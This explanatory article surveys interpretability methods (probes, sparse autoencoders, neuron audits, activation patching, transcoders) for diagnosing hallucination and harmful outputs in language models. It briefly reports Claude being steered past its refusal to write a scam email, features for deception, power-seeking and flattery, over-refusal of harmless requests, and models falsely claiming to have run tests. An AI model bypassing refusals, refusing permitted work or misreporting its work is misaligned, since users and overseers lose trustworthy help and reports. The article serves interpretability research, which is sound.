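# Diagnosing hallucination and harmful outputs in large language models with interpretability tools

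## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes how likely each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers set up a network of simple arithmetic units, and a training procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside it until its predictions improve. No programmer writes the rules behind the model's answers, and developers can read all of these numbers and still not know why it gave a particular answer. Interpretability researchers try to find out by studying the model's internal computation.

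Some researchers and many journalists hope that interpretability tools will help developers fix three familiar failures of large language models: false statements presented as fact, harmful text, and answers that don't help the person who asked. They claim that developers could find the causes of these failures if researchers could trace what a model's neurons, its basic units, do while it generates text. These neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so their meaning is imprecise.

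### Where the claim comes from

The core of the claim appeared in an October 2023 statement by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The company wrote that researchers understand the arithmetic of each neuron exactly but cannot explain how it produces a model's behaviour. As a result, failures are "hard to diagnose" and researchers do not clearly know how to fix them. Studying neurons one at a time had not helped. In a small language model, a single neuron was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Anthropic's researchers instead looked for patterns across many neurons, which they called features. They broke down a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features with narrower meanings, such as DNA sequences, legal language or nutrition statements. The model was tiny compared with a chatbot, and Anthropic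 did not mention hallucination. The company hoped the method would "eventually" let people monitor and steer models from the inside.

Later versions of the claim named specific failures. By May 2024 Anthropic had repeated the exercise on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Time reported that the researchers had found features for unsafe code, toxic speech and manipulative behaviour, and could alter the model's behaviour by suppressing them. An Anthropic brochure, *Unlocking AI understanding*, listed hallucination among the things that interpretability "could" improve. Fortune (2025) said that a further advance at the company had important implications for making models safer and more reliable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the most ambitious version of the claim in April 2025. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he described a future checkup that would find most of what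 is wrong with a model, including tendencies to deceive and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safety training). He wrote that Anthropic aimed to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

Those claims are about the future, but other writers use the present tense. *Why AI Models Hallucinate and How to Fix Them*, from the Montreal research institute Mila, describes tools for "identifying and neutralizing the origins of hallucinations" inside a model. Robinson (2026), in *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?*, wrote that teams can already find and remove the circuits behind biased or unwanted outputs without damaging overall performance. Belinkov's *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, a published summary of a talk, says that targeted changes to neurons can "surgically remove" harmful behaviours. A claim that a tool already removes the cause of a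 failure needs much more evidence than a hope that one will, and the main difficulty is deciding what would count as evidence. The promise about useless answers is the vaguest of the three, and the closest thing to one is the brochure's phrase "more reliable, predictable outputs".

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata disputed even the premise in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that most neurons are legible. The essay put the subject back in the news. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied sharply that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. If Cammarata is right, tracing becomes easier, but researchers would still have to establish whether a traced cause is the real one.

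### How a model produces the next token

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. It then looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta that many researchers study, has about 128,000 tokens on its list and a vector of 4,096 numbers for each.

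These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in that model. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Each layer reads it and adds to it, so later layers can still use what earlier ones contributed.

A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. For example, the vector at "is" can pick up from earlier positions that the sentence concerns a capital and that the country is France. The MLP works on each position separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines neurons as the hidden units of a model's MLP layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 in each layer. A neuron multiplies the numbers in the residual stream by its own input weights, adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple function. (In many recent models, it multiplies two such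 results together.) The result is a single number, the neuron's activation at that token.

The neuron then passes its result on. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain, it adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. If $x$ is the residual stream at some position, $a_i$ the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ its fixed vector, the neurons of one layer together do this:

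$$x_{\text{new}} = x + a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + \dots + a_n w_n$$

The $w$'s stay fixed after training, while the $a$'s change with every token. A neuron with an activation of zero adds nothing, and doubling a neuron's activation doubles what it adds without changing the direction.

After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with a stored vector for each token on the list, which yields a score $z_t$ for every token $t$. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

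$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

Here "Paris" should be by far the most likely token. The program picks a token, usually one of the most likely, appends it to the prompt and runs the whole computation again to get the next one.

No step in this sequence checks whether the sentence is true. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains how the model's parameters, or weights, are set. They start out random, the model predicts the next word in a snippet of text, and a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. This happens trillions of times. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, but it still produces true and false sentences through the same arithmetic.

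A model's weights stay fixed while it runs, but its activations depend on the prompt. Activations include the residual stream and the outputs of single neurons. Researchers can record weights and activations, and can also change them to see how the model's output changes.

### Features, probes and steering

A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. One such neuron was active on both citations and Korean text. Someone who sees only that a polysemantic neuron is active learns little about what the model is processing.

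A feature is a direction in activation space that represents one concept. A direction is a fixed combination of neuron activations, for instance a lot of neuron 12, a little of neuron 340 and a negative amount of neuron 7. Researchers usually find features by training a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic found a feature that was active when users asked about the Golden Gate Bridge or red suspension bridges in general.

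Steering means adding or removing a feature or other direction during a run to change what the model writes. In the simplest case, the researcher replaces $x$ with $x + \alpha d$, where $d$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Anthropic amplified the bridge feature this way and put the resulting model online for 24 hours. The model brought up the bridge in response to almost any question.

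A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the model's activations. Suppose researchers collect 1,000 statements, half of them false, run each through the model and save the residual stream vector at the last token. They then fit a probe with one weight per number in that vector, so that the weighted sum is high for false statements and low for true ones. Probes take little compute, but they need labelled examples of the exact property they are meant to detect. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. If the false statements happen to contain the word "not" more often than the true ones, the probe may do well by detecting negation.

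Researchers commonly grade probes and other detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. If a detector of false claims gives two false claims scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two true claims 0.6 and 0.1, it ranks three of the four pairs of a false and a true claim correctly. The exception is the pair scored 0.4 and 0.6, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

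AUROC is easy to misread because it doesn't account for how rare the failure is. For example, a good detector might be set to catch 90% of false claims and wrongly flag 5% of true ones. If 100 out of 10,000 claims are false, it would flag 90 false claims and 495 true ones, so only about 15% of the claims it flags would be false.

### The three failures

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents fluently as fact. When the data scientist Teresa Kubacka asked ChatGPT about a "cycloidal inverted electromagnon", a phenomenon she had made up, it gave a plausible explanation with plausible citations. Some researchers dislike the word "hallucination" because it suggests a mind that perceives things, but it is still commonly used.

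A larger problem is that the word "hallucination" covers several different errors. In Kubacka's case there was nothing to know, and the model produced an answer anyway. A model that repeats a popular misconception has learned something false. Other errors contradict a document the model should have followed. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer after the airline's chatbot described a refund rule that the airline's own policy ruled out. People often call mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic hallucinations too. There is no reason to expect all these errors to have the same internal cause. A signal that marks missing knowledge might detect the made-up physics but miss the misconception, so any result about "hallucination" depends on which errors the researchers tested.

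Harmful output is text that does damage or helps someone to do it. The standard example is a model giving instructions for making a weapon to a user who asked for them, when it should have refused. A model can also produce harmful output in response to a harmless request, as when a programmer asks for ordinary code and gets code with a security hole in it. The first case is partly about recognising what the user wants. Looking for signs of a dangerous request won't detect the second, because the request was ordinary.

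Useless answers are the most loosely defined category. The best-studied kind is over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request. For example, a user asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), and the model refuses to discuss killing. Other answers look helpful but are not. A model may claim to have run tests that it did not run, or it may make a real attempt at a task and fail. The false claim about the tests could also count as a hallucination. The categories overlap, and researchers define their boundaries differently.

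### Detection, explanation and repair

The claim that a tool "finds and fixes the cause" of a failure combines at least three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

The weakest of them is detection, which requires an internal signal that predicts the failure on texts not used to build the signal. Sharkey and colleagues point out that activations contain so many numbers that a probe can easily pick up a coincidental pattern in its training data, and they advise testing on data that differ in kind from the training set. A fair test also compares the signal with methods that take less compute, such as asking the model how sure it is. If the model's answers predict its errors just as well, the internal signal adds nothing.

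Explaining a failure requires more evidence. Researchers must name a cause, change it, and show that the failure changes as they predicted. They usually do this with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of two prompts that differ only in the country, "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". If copying an activation from the Italian run into the French one changes the answer from Paris to Rome, that activation carries something that distinguishes the two countries. The experiment doesn't show which activations carry information common to both runs, such as that the answer should be a city.

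Without an intervention of this sort, a convincing explanation is weak evidence. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) named their paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found regions that predicted emotion. They argue that interpretability has the same problem, because probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random and which have therefore learned nothing. So researchers need to compare a proposed explanation with explicit alternatives, including the possibility that any direction of the same size would have had the same effect.

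Interventions can also mislead. Quanta Magazine describes cases in which researchers switched off part of a model and other parts took over its work, so a component may matter even though removing it changes nothing. In other cases it describes, researchers had strong evidence that a concept was stored in one place but could still alter the model's knowledge of it by editing somewhere else. An edit may therefore work without touching the place where the model normally keeps the fact. For these reasons, the prediction has to be specific enough that few wrong explanations would lead to it. Predicting only that the output will change is a poor test, since almost any large enough disturbance changes the output. A much better prediction is that the model will stop inventing authors for papers it has never seen but will still name the correct authors for famous ones.

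Repair means that the failure becomes rarer over many cases and nothing else gets noticeably worse. A model that declines every question never hallucinates or helps with a weapon, but it is useless, so a test of a repair for either of the first two failures has to count needless refusals. It should also check unrelated skills. The most demanding standard, according to Sharkey and colleagues, is to beat the alternatives, such as more training, better instructions in the prompt, or a filter on the output, on real tasks that were not chosen to favor the method. These alternatives can repair a failure without anyone knowing its cause. Developers can also have a correct explanation but no safe way to act on it, if the model needs the mechanism at fault for other tasks.

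Time reported that Claude wrote code with an exploitable bug when Anthropic's researchers stimulated its unsafe-code feature, and harmless code when they suppressed it. Both changes were as predicted, which is decent evidence that the feature can cause Claude to write insecure code. These results do not show whether the feature was active when Claude had written insecure code for ordinary users, and a few examples cannot show how often suppressing it would help or what else that would impair. The researchers said they needed more study to know whether such features could reliably make a model safer.

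## Units of meaning inside a model: neurons or learned features

Anthropic's researchers found the unsafe-code feature by training a second network on Claude 3 Sonnet's activations instead of searching the model's own neurons, an approach most of the field had abandoned by then. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components*, a summary of the 2023 work, explains that individual neurons had no consistent relationship to what the network did.

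Neurons that respond to unrelated things make a model harder to repair as well as to explain. Suppose a neuron active on both citations and Korean text contributes to a fabricated citation. Switching it off might prevent the fabrication but might also make the model worse at Korean.

### Three features in two neurons

For years the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

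Suppose a small model has to represent three features (Korean text, citations and HTTP requests) with only two neurons. If each neuron stood for one feature, the model could represent only two of them. It can represent all three by giving each feature its own combination of the two activations. Drawn as arrows, the combinations point 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for Korean, (−0.5, 0.87) for citations and (−0.5, −0.87) for HTTP requests. When a text has two of the features, each neuron's activation is the sum of its values for those features.

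To read a feature back, multiply each neuron's activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and add the two products. For a citation, the citation score is (−0.5 × −0.5) + (0.87 × 0.87), which is 1. These are all the scores:

| The text contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Korean score | Citation score | HTTP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A citation | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
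| An HTTP request | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Korean and a citation | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If later layers treat negative scores as zero, the model recovers any single feature perfectly. If two features occur at once, it recovers each at half strength, and if all three occur, they cancel out. So the scheme works only if the features are sparse, meaning few of them occur together. Most features of real text are sparse. For example, few passages contain Korean, and fewer contain both Korean and an HTTP request.

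Both neurons in this model are polysemantic. Neuron 1 has the same activation, −0.5, for citations and for HTTP requests, so nobody could tell the two apart from that neuron alone. A researcher who set neuron 1 to zero to fix a problem with citations would erase the Korean feature completely, but would only cut the scores of the citation and HTTP features from 1 to 0.75.

In the example, any two features overlap by half, but in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of the vectors in Llama-3.1-8B, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64. A model could therefore store many more features than dimensions with little interference. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the conditions for this as far fewer active features in a text than neurons in the model, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible combinations of features. With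 100 features and at most three active at a time, there are 166,751 possible combinations.

Small networks do learn such schemes. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, published in September 2022 on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. When many features were active at once, the networks kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, the networks stored more of them than they had dimensions, sometimes in regular shapes such as the triangle above. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that a model may use both kinds of storage, giving its most important or frequent features their own neurons and compressing the others.

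However, neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a model has two neurons and stores two features as (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, yet both neurons are active for both features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, lists this kind of rotation and random effects of training as rival explanations for polysemanticity, and notes that nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* also distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one explanation of it.

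### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

If superposition is the cause, the remedy is to find the directions and describe each activation as a sum of a few of them. A sparse autoencoder does this without a predefined list of features. It takes an activation vector $x$ from the model and approximately reconstructs it in three steps.

The encoder compares $x$ with each entry in a large dictionary and gives the entry a score. It then sets all negative scores to zero. The result is the sparse code $f$, a long list of numbers, most of them zero, which record how strongly each feature is present. Finally, the decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its number in the code and adds up the results to get $\hat{x}$, an approximate copy of $x$. In symbols:

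$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the vectors $b_e$ and $b_d$ are what the autoencoder learns. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over a huge number of recorded activations:

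$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total of the numbers in the code, and $\lambda$ sets how much it matters. (Researchers keep every column of $W_d$ at length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could dodge the penalty by shrinking the code and stretching the directions.)

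The penalty leads the autoencoder to the original features. In the two-neuron model, the vector for a citation is (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary that contains the citation direction can reproduce this vector with a single entry of 1, so its penalty is $\lambda \times 1$. A dictionary made of the neurons' own axes could reproduce it just as exactly, but would need two entries, 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of $\lambda \times 1.37$. Over many examples the first dictionary has the lower loss, so training favours it.

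The penalty also makes the autoencoder consistently underestimate how active its features are. If the true strength of a feature is 1, the loss is lowest at $1 - \lambda/2$. A more serious limitation is that the loss measures only how short and accurate the descriptions of activations are, not what the features mean or how the model computes its output. Researchers have to guess what a feature stands for from the texts on which it is active. They also can't treat an interpretable feature as evidence of superposition, because these methods can recover interpretable features even where there is no superposition, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out.

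### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

For *Towards Monosemanticity*, the paper behind Anthropic's October 2023 announcement, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the 512 neurons of a one-layer model. To test whether the features were easier to understand than the neurons, one of the researchers rated examples of both from 0 to 14 without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it, and the median feature scored 12.

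The paper also showed that training a larger dictionary on the same neurons split some features into several narrower ones. A feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, became three features for different kinds of base64 text. So there may be no single correct list of a model's features, and a diagnosis can depend on the size of the dictionary, which is still a difficulty for researchers.

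In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model instead of on the neurons. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

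Besides the Golden Gate Bridge and unsafe code, the researchers found features for bias, deception, power-seeking, flattery and dangerous or criminal content. They tested some of these by steering. Claude normally refused to write a scam email, but it wrote one when they strongly amplified a feature for scams. When they amplified a feature for flattery, Claude effusively praised a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "stop and smell the roses".

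The researchers warned against reading too much into the existence of such features. Knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different, and a deception feature might be active whenever Claude reads a spy novel.

Their dictionaries were also far from complete. Claude could name all the boroughs of London, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. About 65% of the entries in that dictionary were never active. The researchers thought finding every feature in every layer could take much more computing power than training the model had taken. If the feature responsible for a failure is missing from the dictionary, the list of active features won't reveal the omission, and someone diagnosing the failure may blame a related feature on the list instead.

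### The case for going back to neurons

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata attacked the original reason for building these dictionaries. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup, and had helped establish the idea of superposition by co-writing a 2020 paper on InceptionV1, an image-recognition model. That model contained the field's most famous polysemantic neuron, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor*, he now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape common to both.

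Cammarata also trained new versions of InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable. After he added ordinary architectural improvements from later models, keeping the size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of them were. He then varied the size of the network by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, where a larger network had several neurons for different kinds of car. This doesn't fit the explanation that networks pack unrelated things together because they are short of neurons, which predicts the most mixing in the smallest networks.

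The essay's evidence on language models is less developed. Neurons in many recent models can have negative as well as positive activations, and Cammarata calls each sign a pole of the neuron. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

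He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons adding neighbouring cases during training. One neuron was first active on the letters "iy", later on "diy", and finally on "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last cases would call the neuron polysemantic.

One objection is that an ingenious auditor can find a link between almost any two topics. Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on what the auditor counts as one job and which activations the auditor ignores as too weak. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, is weakly active on stories of other voyages and on steam engines. He advises against treating the 90% as a precise score. The better test is whether someone can use a short description of a neuron to predict what it will do.

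Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues ran tests of this kind on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in their November paper. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer's MLP consists of many smaller MLPs called experts, and a component called the router picks a few of them for each token. The researchers first tested how many activations matter by setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero on each token. The model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) rose by only 2.9%. So a neuron's weak activations, which are often the hardest to interpret, make little difference to the model's predictions.

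They then sorted each neuron's strong activations into groups, called modes, according to which earlier neurons drive the activation and which later ones depend on it. Two texts with nothing obvious in common can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. The researchers also found some genuinely polysemantic neurons and others with rare extra modes, such as a neuron for Colorado that is occasionally used for tornadoes.

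AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given only the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since almost any sensible description of a neuron that responds to Colorado would pass it. A harder test switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These last two results are much stronger evidence that the descriptions are accurate, because vague or wrong ones would not have produced them.

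Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead mainly at what a neuron contributes to the output. Because a neuron's output vector is fixed, a neuron that is active on many kinds of text may still do the same thing each time. They read these vectors with the J-lens, a tool that turns an internal vector into the words it makes more likely. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a question about a password-cracking tool and on a question about the Gospels, which looks like a clear case of polysemanticity. In both cases it makes "John" more likely: the tool is John the Ripper, and John is the traditional author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention the name.

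In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This does not confirm Cammarata's 90%, because the two figures measure different things. Cammarata counted how many jobs a pole has across all the texts that activate it, while Shone and Dunlap counted how often a neuron does two jobs at the same moment. They would not count a neuron that did one job in one text and an unrelated job in another. Their measure may still be more useful for diagnosing a particular output, since the researcher wants to know what the neuron did on that occasion.

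They also answered two other objections to using neurons as units of meaning. They moved a neuron's output to other layers and found that it keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. And although they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A researcher who wants to know why a model gave a wrong date can therefore expect to find a group of interpretable neurons responsible for the error.

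### How many neurons, and on which texts

Even if we can understand each neuron, there may be too many to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a post by inneratom-ai on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test of weak activations on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons a model has to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than Goodfire's 2.9%.

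In all four families of ordinary models (those without experts), the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needs still rises steeply. The other families show the same pattern to a lesser degree:

| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
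|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

inneratom-ai also questioned how typical Goodfire's figure is. Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched, the one that processes every token. Counting that expert too, their method keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons instead of 7.8%. A more efficient ranking of all the neurons together brings this down to 12%. In addition, neurons inside experts may look clean partly because the router has already sorted the tokens for them. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method in two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective. The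 study has not run that check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

These numbers are compatible with the 90% estimate, because inneratom-ai counted how many neurons matter and did not test what they mean. A diagnosis also doesn't have to account for all 286,000, since that many are needed to preserve the model's predictions in general, but a single prediction may depend on far fewer. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the model's prediction barely changed after the researchers removed every neuron in six layers except six specialised ones and four that are always active. For many prompts, however, they found no such small group, and it is not known whether none exists or their search missed it.

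In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters raised another objection, that Goodfire's results depend on which documents the researchers used, and asked for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to a model) and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. The objection is strong for diagnosis, because people investigate a model when it has done something strange, often on a strange input, and an average over ordinary text gives little weight to a neuron's rare uses.

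The best-known critics responded in October, before Goodfire had published its measurements. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Goodfire's November tests answer the charge that the idea is a hunch better than the charge that it doesn't help. Jacob Hilton, who estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, added that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because a label for every neuron would not explain how thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata considers it an open question how important such combinations are. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but thought it did little to change the overall picture.

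### What each outcome would mean for diagnosis

If neurons turn out to be good units, diagnosis becomes cheaper and more direct. A researcher could record which neurons were active when a model invented a court case, look up their descriptions and switch off the suspects. There would be no second network to train and no part of the activation that the second network failed to reproduce. Shone and Dunlap have already tried neurons as detectors of harmful text, with mixed results. The unexplained remainder would still be large, however. If 2% to 4% of neurons resist description and a model uses 286,000 on a token, some 6,000 to 11,000 of those are a mystery. (These figures come from two different models, so this is only a rough guide.)

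If neurons don't explain a model's behavior on the unusual inputs that matter most, researchers will need features learned by sparse autoencoders and related methods such as transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input. Every diagnosis will then depend on a dictionary of features that is incomplete and whose entries change with its size. A researcher who finds no feature for the cause of a failure won't know whether the model has no such feature or the dictionary missed it.

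The right unit may also differ between parts of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Two of the reasons are that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and that the residual stream needs compression much more. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, about 459,000 neurons all add their vectors to a stream only 4,096 numbers wide, so those vectors have to overlap. If Linsefors is right, the 2023 autoencoders untangled neurons that may not have needed untangling, while the 2024 ones, which Anthropic trained on the residual stream, addressed a real problem. Researchers would then use neurons to find out what a layer computed, and learned features to find out what information passed from one layer to the next.

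## Tracing an output back to the features that caused it

When a model invents a court case, hundreds of features could be active for each token, and many of them may have no effect on the answer. To find the ones that do, researchers can change activations one at a time and watch the output. This method, called activation patching, turned "Paris" into "Rome" in the earlier example. Since 2025, researchers have also been able to estimate the influence of all the active features together and draw the result as an attribution graph, but only on an approximate copy of the model.

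### Patching one activation at a time

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of activation patching that they named causal tracing to look for the places where GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model from OpenAI, recalls facts. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they ran the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save the residual stream at every token and layer.
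2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses track of the subject and usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back the clean vector at one token and one layer. The rest of the computation then continues from there.

If the restored vector carries what the model needs, "Seattle" becomes likely again. The indirect effect of that vector is the gain in the probability of the correct answer:

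$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

The total effect, $P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$, is the probability lost to the noise. Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 60% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 35% in the restored run. The indirect effect is 25 percentage points out of a total effect of 50, so restoring this one vector recovers half of the loss. Researchers still use the method, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports results as this kind of percentage.

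Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Vectors at the end of the prompt also mattered, as expected, because the model computes its prediction there, but the effect at the subject's last token was a new finding. Restoring the MLP outputs at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention, so Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model finishes processing its name.

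These averages hide a lot of variation. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) repeated the analysis and found a less stable pattern, which many individual facts didn't show. Finding where a model recalls a fact also doesn't establish that this is the best place to edit it.

Causal tracing has other drawbacks as a way to diagnose failures. It requires a separate run for each location tested, and GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so a ten-token prompt has 480 residual stream vectors and about three million neuron activations to test. It also identifies only a location. A vector of 1,600 numbers in layer 15 may contain everything the model has computed about the Space Needle, and restoring the whole vector doesn't show which part of it produced "Seattle". Finally, the researcher needs a clean run to copy from, and if a model gives a false answer to a question it can't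 answer, there may be no correct run to use.

### Replacing the MLPs with transcoders

In March 2025 Anthropic published a method that traces individual features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model released in October 2024.

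The method starts with a transcoder, which takes an MLP's input and predicts its output. A sparse autoencoder instead rebuilds the activation it was given, so it can describe the information before and after an MLP but not what the MLP did in between. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives each feature an encoder vector, which determines how active the feature is for a given input, and a decoder vector, which is what the feature adds to the output. The formulas are the same as for a sparse autoencoder, except that training compares the result with the MLP's output instead of the original activation.

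The advantage of transcoders is that a fixed weight sets the direct influence of one feature on a later one. Suppose an early feature has the decoder vector (2, 1) and a later feature has the encoder vector (1, −1). Each unit of activation in the early feature adds (2 × 1) + (1 × −1) = 1 to the later feature's input. With sparse autoencoders, the researcher has to work out how the MLPs between the two features respond, which depends on everything else in the residual stream.

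Many researchers train a separate transcoder for each layer. Those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features each. Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input from one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. This shortens the explanations, because models often repeat or amplify a concept through many layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features in the first layer. The shorter explanation may leave out something real, because the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph doesn't show.

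Training these networks takes a lot of computing power. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI. Their largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Haiku.

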